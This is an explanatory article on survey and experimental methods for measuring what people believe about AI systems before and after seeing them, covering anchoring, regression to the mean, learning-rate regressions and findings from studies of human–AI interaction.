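# Asking people what they believe and want before they see an AI system, and how the asking can bias their later feedback

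## Why ask people for their views before showing them an AI system?

Researchers who study how people respond to AI systems often ask participants what they expect or want from a system before they watch a demonstration, talk to a chatbot or read its output. The researchers then compare these answers with what the participants say later. Economists and political scientists do the same when they study how people react to facts about inflation, immigration or foreign aid.

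Asking people for their views beforehand lets researchers see how those views change. Suppose two people watch the same demonstration of a coding assistant, and afterwards each predicts that it will succeed at 70% of the tasks they give it. If one had expected 30% and the other 90%, the first was pleasantly surprised and the second was disappointed. A researcher who has only their final answers can't see this difference.

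The 30% and the 90% are priors, meaning what a person believes or prefers before seeing the system. Each 70% is a posterior, what the person believes or prefers afterward. Exposure is whatever happened in between, such as seeing a demonstration, using the system or reading something it produced. Feedback means the ratings, choices or corrections that people give on an AI system's output, for research or for training. Researchers can't observe a prior directly, so they rely on a person's answer to a question about it, called the measured prior. That answer can be inaccurate if the person rounds, misreads the scale, or had never thought about the matter before being asked.

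Some priors are beliefs about facts, such as "it will succeed 70% of the time", which anyone can check by running the assistant on a few hundred tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) scripted the AI's answers, so they knew its true accuracy on grammar correction, travel planning and questions about images. They could then compare each participant's stated belief with the correct figure. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021), a review of studies in which economists give people a fact and measure what changes, lists other advantages of asking about facts that can be checked. Respondents are more likely to interpret the question the same way, and the researcher can pay them for accuracy.

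Preferences and values can't be checked against a figure like this. If someone says an assistant should be brief, no test can show that she is wrong. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people how important it was that an AI language model reflect their values. The answers averaged 54 on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 26, and there is no correct answer to compare them with. Researchers can therefore judge whether a revised belief is more accurate than the old one, but not whether a revised preference is. The person may have discovered something about what they like, gone along with what the model suggested, or had no settled preference when first asked.

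### What the first answer is good for

The most direct use is to measure learning. One viewer's answer rose by 40 points and the other's fell by 20. If the assistant got seven out of ten tasks right in the demonstration, both answers moved all the way from the prior to the evidence. Their learning rate, the share of that distance that a person's answer moves, would then be 100%, which is unusually high. Someone who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, will stop short of the evidence if they put any weight on their prior. The 240 participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues moved only about half as much as the rule prescribes.

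People don't all start from a neutral view of an AI system, so it's useful to ask what they believe before they see it. Biswas and colleagues had each participant work through the three tasks in sequence with the same AI. Participants who finished one task believing the AI was 10 points more accurate began the next with estimates 3 to 4 points higher, although accuracy at grammar is poor evidence of accuracy at travel planning. Vague first answers don't help much. If someone calls a system "fairly reliable" and then learns that it succeeds 70% of the time, it's unclear whether she should raise or lower her estimate.

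Unless researchers ask for people's views beforehand, they can't tell someone who switched to the AI's side from someone who had agreed with it all along. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports an experiment that recorded beliefs before and after an AI response. Participants switched to the AI's opposing stance in 21.0% of cases and did not change their belief at all in 22.1%.

Researchers also want to know who responds differently, which averages show poorly. The two viewers' mean expectation rose from 60% to 70%, but neither viewer's own expectation rose by 10 points. If the sceptic had started at 50%, the average change would have been zero. Haaland and colleagues give a real example, in which Cruces and co-authors told people where they stood in the income distribution. Some had placed themselves too high and others too low, so accurate information pushed them in opposite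 directions and shrank the average effect. A researcher who knows people's priors can predict which way each group should move and check whether those whose priors were furthest from the information moved most. Economists often read that pattern as a sign that people learned something and were not merely reminded of the topic.

Asking people for their views first can also help researchers interpret their ratings. If a participant gives a heavily caveated answer 35 out of 100, the answer may have been bad, or the participant may never have cared much for caution. PRISM, the dataset that Kirk and colleagues built, should help to separate these cases, because participants scored the importance of attributes such as factuality, safety and creativity before they talked to language models and rated the replies.

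*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed ratings of 29,347 PRISM responses. People who gave an attribute high priority tended to favour models that other participants perceived as strong on that attribute. But when the study measured attributes from the text itself, for instance by counting cautionary phrases as a proxy for safety, stated priorities did not reliably predict which responses people rated highly. Length, which the survey had not asked about, was the feature most strongly associated with ratings. Among replies to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, even though the PRISM team had instructed the models to stay within 50 words.

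Some of the text measures were crude, so part of the mismatch may come from the measures rather than the people. For example, the cautionary phrases bore almost no relation to how safe participants found a reply. Still, participants who wrote in their comments that they wanted shorter answers did give length less weight, including in later conversations. A first answer seems to help interpret ratings mostly when the question is about what people end up rewarding, which researchers won't always know in advance.

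### Asking once or asking twice

Not every study needs to ask people for their views first. In a post-only design, researchers show the system to some people but not others, then ask everyone the question once, at the end. If people are assigned to the groups at random, the unexposed group's answers show roughly what the exposed group would have said without the demonstration, and the difference between the group averages estimates the demonstration's average effect. That is enough to test whether the demonstration raises expectations overall. However, this design doesn't measure how any individual changed, and it needs many respondents because people's answers also vary for reasons unrelated to the demonstration.

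In a repeated-measures design, researchers ask the same question before and after exposure, so they can compare each person's later answer with their earlier one. An unexposed group is still useful, since answers drift between two askings even when nothing has happened. A repeated-measures study can need far fewer respondents than a post-only study, which asks only after exposure. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) takes its comparison of the two from *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021). To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, a post-only study needs around 1,000 respondents, while a repeated-measures study needs 200 to 600, depending on how closely people's two answers correlate.

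The term "repeated measures" can be confusing in this literature. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) also applies it to studies that put each respondent through two opposing conditions in turn and ask questions after each one. Such a study compares the conditions efficiently, but it doesn't record people's prior views because it asks nothing before the first exposure. Studies that let people compare several AI systems have the same limitation. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 returning PRISM participants talked to four models side by side. The comparison alone could not show what they had wanted beforehand, but the researchers had survey answers that the same people had given two years earlier.

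Despite these savings, post-only studies are still the default in political science, according to Liu and Zhang. The main reason is that researchers worry the first question will change the answer to the second.

### How the first answer can distort the second

The best-known mechanism is anchoring, in which a number or answer that came to mind earlier pulls a later estimate towards it. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, demonstrated it with a wheel of fortune. They spun the wheel in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. Participants who got 10 gave a median estimate of 25%, and those who got 65 gave a median of 45%. They had all seen the number come from a wheel, so they had no reason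 to treat it as information. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

The starting number can also be one that people produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman also gave high-school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. Students who saw the numbers in ascending order gave a median estimate of 512, while those who saw them in descending order gave 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. The students apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards from that partial result by far too little. Similarly, a viewer who wrote down 30% before the coding demonstration could adjust upwards from 30 and stop at 55, when she would have said 70 without the earlier question. To guard against this, Kirk and colleagues hid the numbers in PRISM. Participants moved a slider and never saw the score it produced, though presumably they could still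 remember roughly where they had left it.

Consistency pressure can also produce the 55. The viewer would otherwise say 70, but she remembers saying 30 and doesn't want to look like someone who changes her mind after ten minutes. Falk and Zimmermann (2011), in *Preferences for Consistency*, distinguish this from anchoring because anchoring studies document the pull of random, unrelated numbers, whereas consistency concerns a person's own earlier statements and what a reversal would signal about them. The multiplication result makes that distinction somewhat less clear, since those students anchored on numbers they had produced themselves. A clearer difference is that consistency pressure should grow when somebody is judging.

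Falk and Zimmermann tested this by paying people to estimate how many times the letter "e" appeared in each of two texts, which contained the same number. People in one group knew that someone else would see the gap between their two estimates and use it to choose a person for a further paid task. The average gap was 17.3 in that group and 53.8 in the group that nobody assessed. Both groups had a first number in mind, so anchoring alone can't explain the difference. In the unassessed group, people with smaller gaps tended to estimate more accurately. This relationship almost disappeared in the assessed group, so consistency there was little guide to ability. In another of their experiments, people who had committed to a first estimate of the number of peas in a bowl made less use of helpful information. Similarly, a programmer who tells an interviewer that automated code review is useless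 might then watch it catch a real bug, but still rate it 2 out of 5 to appear consistent to the interviewer.

A first question can prime people by bringing certain ideas to mind, even if they haven't given a number or committed to a view. Someone who is asked how worried they are about chatbots inventing facts, and is then shown a chatbot's answer about a medication, may look for errors they would otherwise have missed. A question about how much time AI saves people would presumably make the same reader more generous. Haaland and colleagues point out that asking both exposed and unexposed people at least primes both groups. That protects the comparison between the groups, but both may still differ from the general public, who haven't been asked the question.

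Demand effects occur when participants guess what the researcher is looking for and adjust their answers to fit. A participant who is asked "how much do you trust this assistant?" both before and after a polished demonstration has a fairly strong hint that the researcher is looking for a rise in trust, and she may add ten points to be helpful. In a post-only study she sees the question once and has fewer clues, which is why Haaland and colleagues list stronger demand effects among the possible drawbacks of asking twice.

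These distortions can push in opposite directions and offset one another. Anchoring and consistency pressure hold the second answer close to the first, which shrinks the measured change (statisticians call this attenuation). Demand effects more often enlarge it, and priming could do either. Clifford and colleagues found that repeated-measures and post-only designs tended to give the same results across six studies, while Jordan and colleagues, with 13,163 respondents, found a small but consistent attenuation. Both findings concern the net effect, which can be near zero because nothing distorted the answers or because participants' wish to look consistent offset their wish to please.

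## How is what a person already believed separated from what they learned?

Suppose researchers ask several hundred people what share of programming tasks a coding assistant will complete, and the average answer is 40%. Half of these people, chosen at random, watch a demonstration in which the assistant completes 80% of its tasks. The other half watch nothing. When the researchers repeat the question, the exposed people average 60% and the unexposed people average 44%. (The numbers are invented.)

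The group that saw the demonstration changed by 20 points. The group that didn't see it also changed by 4 points, so the demonstration accounts for about 16.

People who didn't watch the demonstration can also change their answers. Haaland and colleagues mention people who think harder when they see the question a second time, and people who mistyped their first answer. If days pass between the two questions, some will also have read something about AI. Because people were randomly assigned to watch the demonstration, these things should have affected the exposed group about as much, and subtracting the 4 points removes their effect.

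Subtraction doesn't remove side effects of the demonstration. Any demand effect, or anchoring on the number 80, is still included in the 16-point difference. Haaland and colleagues suggest showing some people an irrelevant number to see how much it shifts their answers, or asking again weeks later, since anchoring fades quickly. Subtraction also can't recover the missing change if people moved less because they felt pressure to stay consistent with their first answers.

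The evidence was 40 points above the average prior and the demonstration moved people 16 points towards it, so their learning rate is 16/40 = 0.4. The raw change would have given 0.5. Written as an equation:

posterior = prior + learning rate × (evidence − prior)

Haaland and colleagues list learning rates from several experiments. The rate was 0.39 when Armantier and co-authors showed people a professional inflation forecast, 0.32 when Roth and Wohlfart showed them a recession forecast, and 0.18 when Armona, Fuster and Zafar told them about past house prices. The recession rate fell to 0.13 after two weeks, while the house-price rate was 0.13 after two months, so the house-price effect started smaller but lasted better. People may have forgotten some of what they learned, or the part of the effect that disappeared may have been anchoring rather than learning.

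### Using the differences between people's priors

Dividing one average by another assumes that people moved further if they started further from the evidence. An average shift of 16 points doesn't establish this. Everyone may have moved 40% of the way from their first answer to the 80% they saw. Or the demonstration may have made everyone more enthusiastic and added 16 points to every answer. People who already expected 80% would then say 96%, which is higher than what they saw and hard to call learning.

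Researchers can tell these possibilities apart if people start from different priors. Here is what the first one would look like:

| First answer | Distance to 80% | Second answer, unexposed | Second answer, exposed | Shift due to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | 26% | 50% | 24 |
| 40% | 40 | 44% | 60% | 16 |
| 60% | 20 | 62% | 70% | 8 |

The shift is always 0.4 of the distance. If enthusiasm were the explanation, the last column would show 16 in every row.

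Real answers are messier, so economists fit a regression to everyone at once. The version that Haaland and colleagues recommend is:

change = β0 + β1 × (exposed × gap) + β2 × exposed + β3 × gap + error

"Exposed" is 1 for people who saw the demonstration and 0 for everyone else, and "gap" is the evidence minus the person's measured prior. β1 is the learning rate. β2 measures any shift from exposure that doesn't depend on people's priors, and β3 measures how far unexposed people drift towards the evidence. In the table, β1 is 0.4, β2 is 0 and β3 is 0.1. Under the enthusiasm explanation, β1 would be 0 and β2 would be 16.

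Haaland and colleagues call the β3 term essential, although it seems odd that people would drift towards evidence they haven't seen. Without the term, the estimated learning rate would be 0.5, because all of the exposed group's movement would count as an effect of the demonstration.

### Why noisy answers look like learning

Economists take it as a sign of learning when the people whose first answers were furthest from the evidence change their answers the most. Random error in the first answers can produce the same pattern even when nobody has learned anything.

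A viewer who expects 40% but carelessly leaves the slider at 25% will probably answer closer to 40% if asked again. Very low first answers include many errors like hers, so the people who gave them tend to answer higher the second time, and people who first answered very high tend to answer lower. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

When the change in people's answers is regressed on their first answers, the slope depends on the reliability of the first answers, r, which is the share of their variation that comes from real differences between people and not from error. If nobody's belief changes and each answer has its own independent error, a person's change is the second error minus the first. The first error is also part of the first answer, so the covariance between the change and the first answer is minus the variance of the error. Dividing by the variance of first answers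 gives a slope of −(1 − r).

If answers have a reliability of 0.7 and an average of 40%, people who first said 20% will average 26% the second time, and people who first said 60% will average 54%. The slope of change is −0.3 on the measured prior and +0.3 on the gap between that prior and 80%. A researcher with no unexposed group could therefore report a learning rate of 0.3, about what Roth and Wohlfart found for recession forecasts, even if the demonstration taught nobody anything. Recruiting only sceptics makes this worse, because people who first said 10% would average 19% the next time, and the demonstration would seem to have persuaded them.

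Medical researchers have run into the same problem. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, describe trials in which blood-pressure drugs seemed to work best for patients with the highest initial readings. The pattern disappeared under a more appropriate analysis. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, show mathematically that first scores are always correlated with changes in score, usually negatively.

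An unexposed group solves this problem only for the case where nobody learns. Its members make the same kinds of errors, so β3 absorbs the false slope of 0.3 and β1 correctly comes out at 0. When people do learn, noise shrinks β1 to r times the true learning rate. With a true rate of 0.4 and a reliability of 0.7, the regression would give 0.28. The rest of the learning would appear in β2 as a boost of 4.8 points that seems unrelated to people's priors, so it would look like enthusiasm. Dividing the averages still gives 0.4, because random errors cancel out across many people, but that calculation can't detect enthusiasm.

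If researchers know the reliability, they can correct the slope. Chiolero and colleagues describe a method from the statistician Nils Blomqvist, where b is the observed slope of change on the first answer and k is 1 − r:

corrected slope = (b + k)/(1 − k)

If nobody learned, b would be −0.3 and the corrected slope would be 0. If people learned at a rate of 0.4, the exposed group's observed slope would be −0.58 and the corrected slope would be −0.4. Chiolero and colleagues tested the method on simulated growth data for 500 children, repeating each simulation 1,000 times. On average, it recovered the true relationship, even when measurement error accounted for half of the variation in the measurements.

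In the simulation, the correction also went wrong when k was wrong. This is a problem for surveys because reliability is hard to estimate. Researchers can ask the same question twice in quick succession, but people who remember their first answer may repeat it, error included, which makes the question look more reliable than it is. Haaland and colleagues suggest measuring the same belief in several formats, such as a verbal scale, a number and a set of probabilities, then using one measure to predict another and keeping only what the two have in common. This works if the errors in the measures are random and unrelated, but it makes the survey longer and more tiring.

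### Subtracting the prior or adjusting for it

Random assignment balances groups only on average. Suppose that, by luck, the exposed group started at 43% and the unexposed group at 37%. Researchers then have to decide how much of this 6-point head start to remove from the final difference. They can fit:

posterior = a + b × prior + c × exposed

Here c is the effect of exposure, and b is the share of a difference in first answers that would have lasted until the second question without the exposure. This is regression on the prior, also called analysis of covariance (ANCOVA). *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* points out that two simpler analyses are special cases of it. A change-score analysis, which compares how much each group's answers moved, fixes b at 1, while a comparison of final answers alone fixes b at 0.

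b is usually between 0 and 1 because answers are noisy and people have second thoughts. If b is 0.5 and the true effect is 16 points, the groups will finish at 61.5% and 42.5%. Comparing the final answers gives 19 points, which is too high because it ignores the 6-point head start. Comparing the changes gives 18.5 − 5.5 = 13 points, which is too low because it assumes that the whole head start would have lasted. Regression subtracts half of the head start from the final difference, which gives 19 − 3 = 16 points.

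Chance differences between groups average out over many randomised studies, so all three methods estimate the same effect. According to *Lord's 'paradox' explained* (2023), a paper on change scores, researchers generally prefer regression because it's more precise. The gain in precision depends on the correlation, ρ, between first and second answers. If both sets of answers have the same variance, the variance of a change-score estimate is 2(1 − ρ) times that of an estimate from the second answers alone. The multiple for regression is 1 − ρ². At a correlation of 0.3, the change-score multiple is 1.4 and the regression multiple is 0.91, so subtracting the first answers gives a less precise estimate than ignoring them. At 0.8, the multiples are 0.40 and 0.36, so the choice between change scores and regression hardly matters.

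Some researchers calculate change scores and also control for the prior. *Analyses of 'change scores' do not estimate causal effects in observational data* (2019) notes that this is equivalent to regressing the final answer on the prior. Subtracting the prior from the final answer lowers the prior's coefficient, b, by exactly 1 and leaves c unchanged. For the same reason, the learning-rate regression above gives the same β1 whether the outcome is the change or the final answer.

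The choice of method matters much more when people decide for themselves whether to watch. Suppose that volunteers start at 55% and stay there, while people who decline start at 35% and stay there. The change-score analysis finds no effect. Regression with b at 0.5 predicts that the volunteers' 20-point lead will shrink to 10 points, and because the lead stays at 20, it estimates that the demonstration had a 10-point effect. This disagreement between the methods is known as Lord's paradox, after a 1967 paper about changes in body weight. *Lord's 'paradox' explained* quotes statisticians who still disagree about which method is less biased in such studies. People's answers can't show which method is right, because that depends on what the volunteers would have said without seeing the demonstration.

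### A first measurement that came too late

Random assignment also doesn't help much if researchers take the first measurement after the treatment has begun. This happened in a field experiment with 388 employees of the retailer Gap, reported in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026). The researchers worked for Microsoft, and all the participants had access to its AI assistant, Copilot.

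In the first part of the day, pairs of employees wrote a plan for adopting AI in their part of the company. Control pairs used Copilot however they liked, while treatment pairs had to meet online, talk the plan through and then have Copilot draft it from the transcript. In the second part, everyone received training and did a writing task alone. The control group learned about Copilot's features, and the treatment group learned to approach AI as a "thought partner". One aim of the study was to find out whether the treatment group's training changed what people believed about AI.

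The researchers asked nine questions about those beliefs after the first task and again after the second. But during the first task, some treatment pairs couldn't connect at all, and 27% produced no document, compared with 4% of control pairs. When the researchers first recorded beliefs, the treatment group was already 0.34 standard deviations below the control group.

When Farach and colleagues regressed final beliefs on the first recorded beliefs, they found no statistically significant difference between the treatment and control groups on any measure. The change scores did show significant differences, both in enthusiasm for exploring and experimenting with AI and in a composite of all the belief questions. On a five-point scale, enthusiasm rose by 0.26 in the treatment group and fell by 0.02 in the control group. They concluded that the treatment group was probably recovering from a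 frustrating first task.

That explanation is plausible, but the regression doesn't prove it. The treatment had already influenced the first recorded belief, so adjusting for that belief can introduce bias. The researchers reported the regression only as a sensitivity check. They couldn't say whether the partnership training had changed anyone's beliefs. If they had asked the nine questions that morning, they could have seen whether the treatment group finished the day above its starting point or just returned to it. They did survey everyone beforehand about their jobs, AI experience and comfort with Copilot, so adding the questions would have taken little extra effort.

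An earlier measurement wouldn't have fixed every problem with the study. Everyone who received the partnership training had also gone through the awkward first task, so the study couldn't fully separate their effects. The control group worked in the morning and the treatment group in the afternoon, which is another possible reason for the treatment group's lower first answers.

### How far should people have moved?

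A learning rate of 0.4 doesn't show whether people learned too little. That depends on how sure they were beforehand and how much evidence they saw. Bayes' rule makes this precise. If each task is an independent trial with the same chance of success, a common version of the rule is:

posterior mean = (n₀ × p₀ + k)/(n₀ + n)

Here p₀ is the prior, n is the number of tasks in the demonstration and k is the number of successes. The person's certainty in the prior is n₀, expressed as an equivalent number of observations. It might be 40 for someone who has watched the assistant attempt 40 tasks, and far lower for someone who has read a couple of reviews.

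Suppose two people both expect the assistant to succeed 40% of the time, then watch it succeed at 8 tasks out of 10. If the first person's prior is worth 10 observations, she should move to (4 + 8)/20 = 60%. If the second person's is worth 40, he should move to (16 + 8)/50 = 48%. The learning rate, n/(n₀ + n) for n new observations and a prior worth n₀, is 0.5 for her and 0.2 for him. A researcher who had recorded only their first answers might call him stubborn, although both followed the rule exactly. The average rate of 0.4 would be correct for someone whose prior was worth 15 observations.

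Researchers can't tell whether someone updated too little from a point estimate of their prior belief alone. They also need to know how certain the person was. Biswas and colleagues reported that people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy moved only half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, but any such figure depends on how strong a prior the researchers put into the rule.

Haaland and colleagues recommend following a numerical question by asking how sure the person is. An answer like "fairly sure" helps separate a firm belief from a guess, but researchers need a numerical answer, such as a range, to calculate n₀. If the person means one standard deviation, a prior of 40% "give or take 15 points" corresponds to an n₀ of about 10 observations, and "give or take 8" to about 40. Researchers can also ask people to assign probabilities to several ranges, although that takes longer and many people find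 probabilities difficult. Even with good answers, comparing sure people with unsure people gives only suggestive evidence, because the two groups probably differ in other ways.

How far people should move also depends on the evidence. If the demonstration had shown 80 successes in 100 tasks, the two people above should have moved to 76% and 69%. A viewer might suspect that the company chose easy tasks and treat the original ten as worth only two. With a prior worth 10 observations, she should then move only to about 47%. Her small movement would reflect distrust of the demonstration, which may be reasonable, so Haaland and colleagues advise asking people how credible they found the information.

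### From beliefs to behaviour

Economists often measure learning to answer another question, such as whether people who expect more of an assistant give it more of their work. Suppose the share of people who hand a task to the assistant is 8 percentage points higher in the exposed group than in the unexposed group. The demonstration raised expectations by 16 points, so each extra point of expectation seems to raise that share by half a percentage point. Dividing 8 by 16 in this way is the simplest form of two-stage least squares, which first estimates how the information changed beliefs and then relates that change to behaviour.

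The calculation assumes that the demonstration affects delegation only through the expected success rate. But the demonstration may also have taught people that the assistant is fast or easy to use. Haaland and colleagues call this cross-learning and cite an experiment in which information about inflation also changed people's expectations of economic growth.

So far, the comparison group has seen nothing, which economists call a passive control. With an active control, both groups receive true but different information. Roth and Wohlfart gave one group a recession forecast from an optimistic forecaster and the other a forecast from a pessimistic one. In the coding example, a second group might watch the assistant complete 60% of a harder set of tasks. If its members also learn at a rate of 0.4 and drift up by 4 points, they will finish at 52%, compared with 60% for those who saw the 80%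 demonstration. Dividing the 8-point difference in answers by the 20-point difference in evidence gives the learning rate of 0.4 again, without using anyone's prior.

Another advantage of active controls is that both groups watch a demonstration, so any effect of simply paying attention to the assistant should largely cancel out. But researchers then need two pieces of true information that differ enough to matter. A passive control is also better for a company that wants to know whether to show customers a demonstration at all.

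The two designs also weight people differently. *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (Balla-Elliott, 2023) shows that a common passive-control regression weights each person by their learning rate times the square of the gap between their prior belief and the signal. If the signal is 80% and everyone learns at the same rate, someone who started at 20% counts nine times as much as someone who started at 60%, and someone who already expected 80% doesn't count at all. In an active-control study where each person is randomly shown one of the same two signals, the weight depends only on the learning rate, so these three people would count equally.

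Some passive-control regressions give people negative weights. Vilfort and Zhang (2023), in *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments*, trace the problem to regressions that predict beliefs from both exposure alone and exposure multiplied by the gap or the prior. Including both terms is harmless when estimating a learning rate, but the fitted line can predict the wrong direction for some people, such as a rise for someone whose belief fell from 85% towards 80%. When the second stage relates these predictions to behaviour, that person's effect gets a negative weight.

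Even without negative weights, the estimate can miss the average effect of beliefs on behaviour, because it gives little weight to people who barely update their beliefs. Balla-Elliott suspects these are often the people whose beliefs matter most to their decisions. A programmer who relies on a coding assistant every day has good reason to find out how well it works, so a demonstration won't change her beliefs much. To weight everyone equally, he compares people with similar learning rates, so that the differences in their beliefs come from random assignment. This raised the estimated effect in five of the six published studies he reanalysed. In a study of how expected earnings influence students' choice of major, it rose from 0.32 to 0.87. The exception was a study of protest participation, where the estimate fell from 0.68 to 0.18, but both figures were very imprecise.

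Both papers reanalysed an experiment by Kumar and co-authors on firms' expectations of economic growth. When Vilfort and Zhang removed the negative weights, the estimates for three outcomes shrank to between one-third and two-thirds of their earlier size. Balla-Elliott's method raised the estimated effect on employment from 0.47 to 1.79. The two methods average over people differently, so both results can be right, but anyone who wants a single number still faces a wide range.

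Balla-Elliott's method is hardest to apply with a passive control, because researchers never see how the unexposed group would have responded to the information. They have to infer this from background characteristics or from how uncertain each person was at the start, which they know only if they asked about it along with the person's prior belief.

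## What have before-and-after studies of AI systems found?

Few studies that question people both before and after they see an AI system include an unexposed group. Instead, researchers usually show different people different evidence, or compare the answers with Bayes' rule or with measured times. These studies have asked about exam questions, faces, programming work and human extinction. In several of them, most people gave the same answer twice, either because they saw nothing worth learning or because they preferred to keep their first answer.

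### From one answer to the next

Users can't test a language model on every question, so they guess from the answers they have seen whether it will get others right. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) describes this guessing as a "human generalization function". The function takes a new question, an earlier question and the model's response to the earlier one, and returns the person's belief that the model will answer the new question correctly.

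In one survey, participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had responded to a different question, and then revised their estimate or kept it. The questions came from 79 sets used to test language models, on subjects ranging from law to keeping track of football players who swap positions. Each participant worked through 15 pairs of questions, and the survey produced 18,972 examples in total. It didn't name the model, so people couldn't rely on a particular product's reputation.

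When questions were paired at random, people mostly didn't change their estimates. That can be sensible, since a correct answer about a sitcom tells you little about arithmetic. To collect more revisions, Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and then used those pairs more often. Revisions are therefore more common in the full dataset than they would be with random pairs.

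BERT's predictions show that people revise their estimates in similar ways. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, BERT correctly distinguished them about 81% of the time, while a rule that used only whether the model's earlier answer was correct was right 60% of the time. BERT also predicted more revisions after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). Asking only for the later estimates would have mixed these revisions with people's general optimism about AI.

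How people generalise from what they see a model do matters because it affects where they use the model. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is more capable, but a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem may conclude that it can handle all of mathematics. If she then gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, it will fail a third of the time, while the first model, which she uses only for arithmetic, will never fail.

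Researchers scored eight language models on how well people's expectations matched the models' answers. The score depends on how cautious the user is. For someone who uses a model whenever she thinks it's more likely to be right than wrong, misplaced trust and misplaced doubt count equally. GPT-4 scored highest by that measure, at 0.569, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored lowest, at 0.466. For someone who insists on 99% confidence, misplaced trust counts 99 times as much as misplaced doubt. Alpaca then scored highest, at 0.392, and GPT-4 lowest, at 0.379.

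The reversal comes from a small difference between the models. At the 99% setting, the score is almost the same as people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong. On those questions, people would give GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right and Alpaca about 61%. The researchers estimated these figures from 500 sampled pairs of questions, using BERT to predict people's second answers instead of collecting them. The argument that a better model can do worse when people use it is sound, but these figures are weak evidence that GPT-4 did.

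### Judging an AI by what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) suggest in *Human Learning about AI* that people generalise badly because they assume an AI will struggle with the same things humans do. They tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT (version 3.5, from August 2023) solved 82% of them, and adults recruited online solved 67%. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, so the share of people who got a problem wrong was almost useless for predicting whether ChatGPT would.

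In the main experiment, 911 participants predicted ChatGPT's performance and 222 predicted a randomly chosen person's. Each participant estimated the chance that ChatGPT (or the person) would solve one problem, learned whether it (or the person) had solved a different problem, and then repeated the first estimate.

Participants' first answers already showed the mistake. They expected ChatGPT to do about 16 points worse on a problem that 60% of people get wrong than on one that 10% get wrong, but its actual results showed no reliable difference. For each additional percentage point of people who got a problem wrong, participants' expectations fell by 0.32 points for ChatGPT and 0.65 points for a person.

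The mistake affected how participants learned. In their second answers, they lowered their estimates more after a failure on an easy problem, and raised them more after a success on a hard one.

This reasoning is sound for people. Suppose a strong student solves 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 70% and 20%. The weak student is six times as likely as the strong one to fail an easy problem (30% against 5%), but only twice as likely to fail a hard one (80% against 40%), so failing an easy problem is stronger evidence that a student is weak. ChatGPT's failures didn't follow this pattern, so its failure on an easy problem was no more informative than its failure on a hard one.

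Dreyfuss and Raux write the mistake as a weighted average:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

Someone with a λ of 1 treats the AI exactly like a person, and someone with a λ of 0 knows which problems it tends to fail.

Everyone in this experiment saw evidence, and the researchers varied which result people saw, much as a study with an active control does. Second thoughts and careless first answers therefore can't easily explain the difference.

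A second experiment tested whether a less human-like AI would lower λ. Its 117 participants made 60 choices between giving a problem to a person and giving it to an AI, and learned after each choice whether the problem had been solved. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for everything. When the researchers presented the same AI as a "black box", that share fell to 15%, and the share who found the best policy rose from 55% to 73%.

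Dreyfuss and Raux also found this pattern outside mathematics. They showed 905 parents and expectant parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. All the answers were equally useless, but some misunderstandings were stranger than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice about where to install the seat is an understandable mistake, while advice about baby food is a strange one. People who saw the strange mistakes lowered their beliefs about Dewey's performance 80% more than the others did. Afterwards, 39% of that group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Only about 6 people in that group (1.3%) and 15 of the others (3.3%) went on to use Dewey, so the evidence about later behaviour is weak.

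People seem to make a similar mistake about an AI's choices. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. Their average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

### Revising a belief again and again

Biswas and colleagues measured how people's beliefs about an AI system changed from trial to trial. At the start of each task, participants estimated how likely the AI was to be right on the next trial. They then completed ten trials. On each one, they either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and gave a new estimate. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images.

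Before the first trial, the researchers measured how firm each person's prior was by asking what they would expect after one correct answer from the AI and after one wrong answer. If someone starts at 60% and says 64% and 54%, her two answers are 10 points apart. One new observation would therefore make up a tenth of her belief, so her prior counts as much as nine observations.

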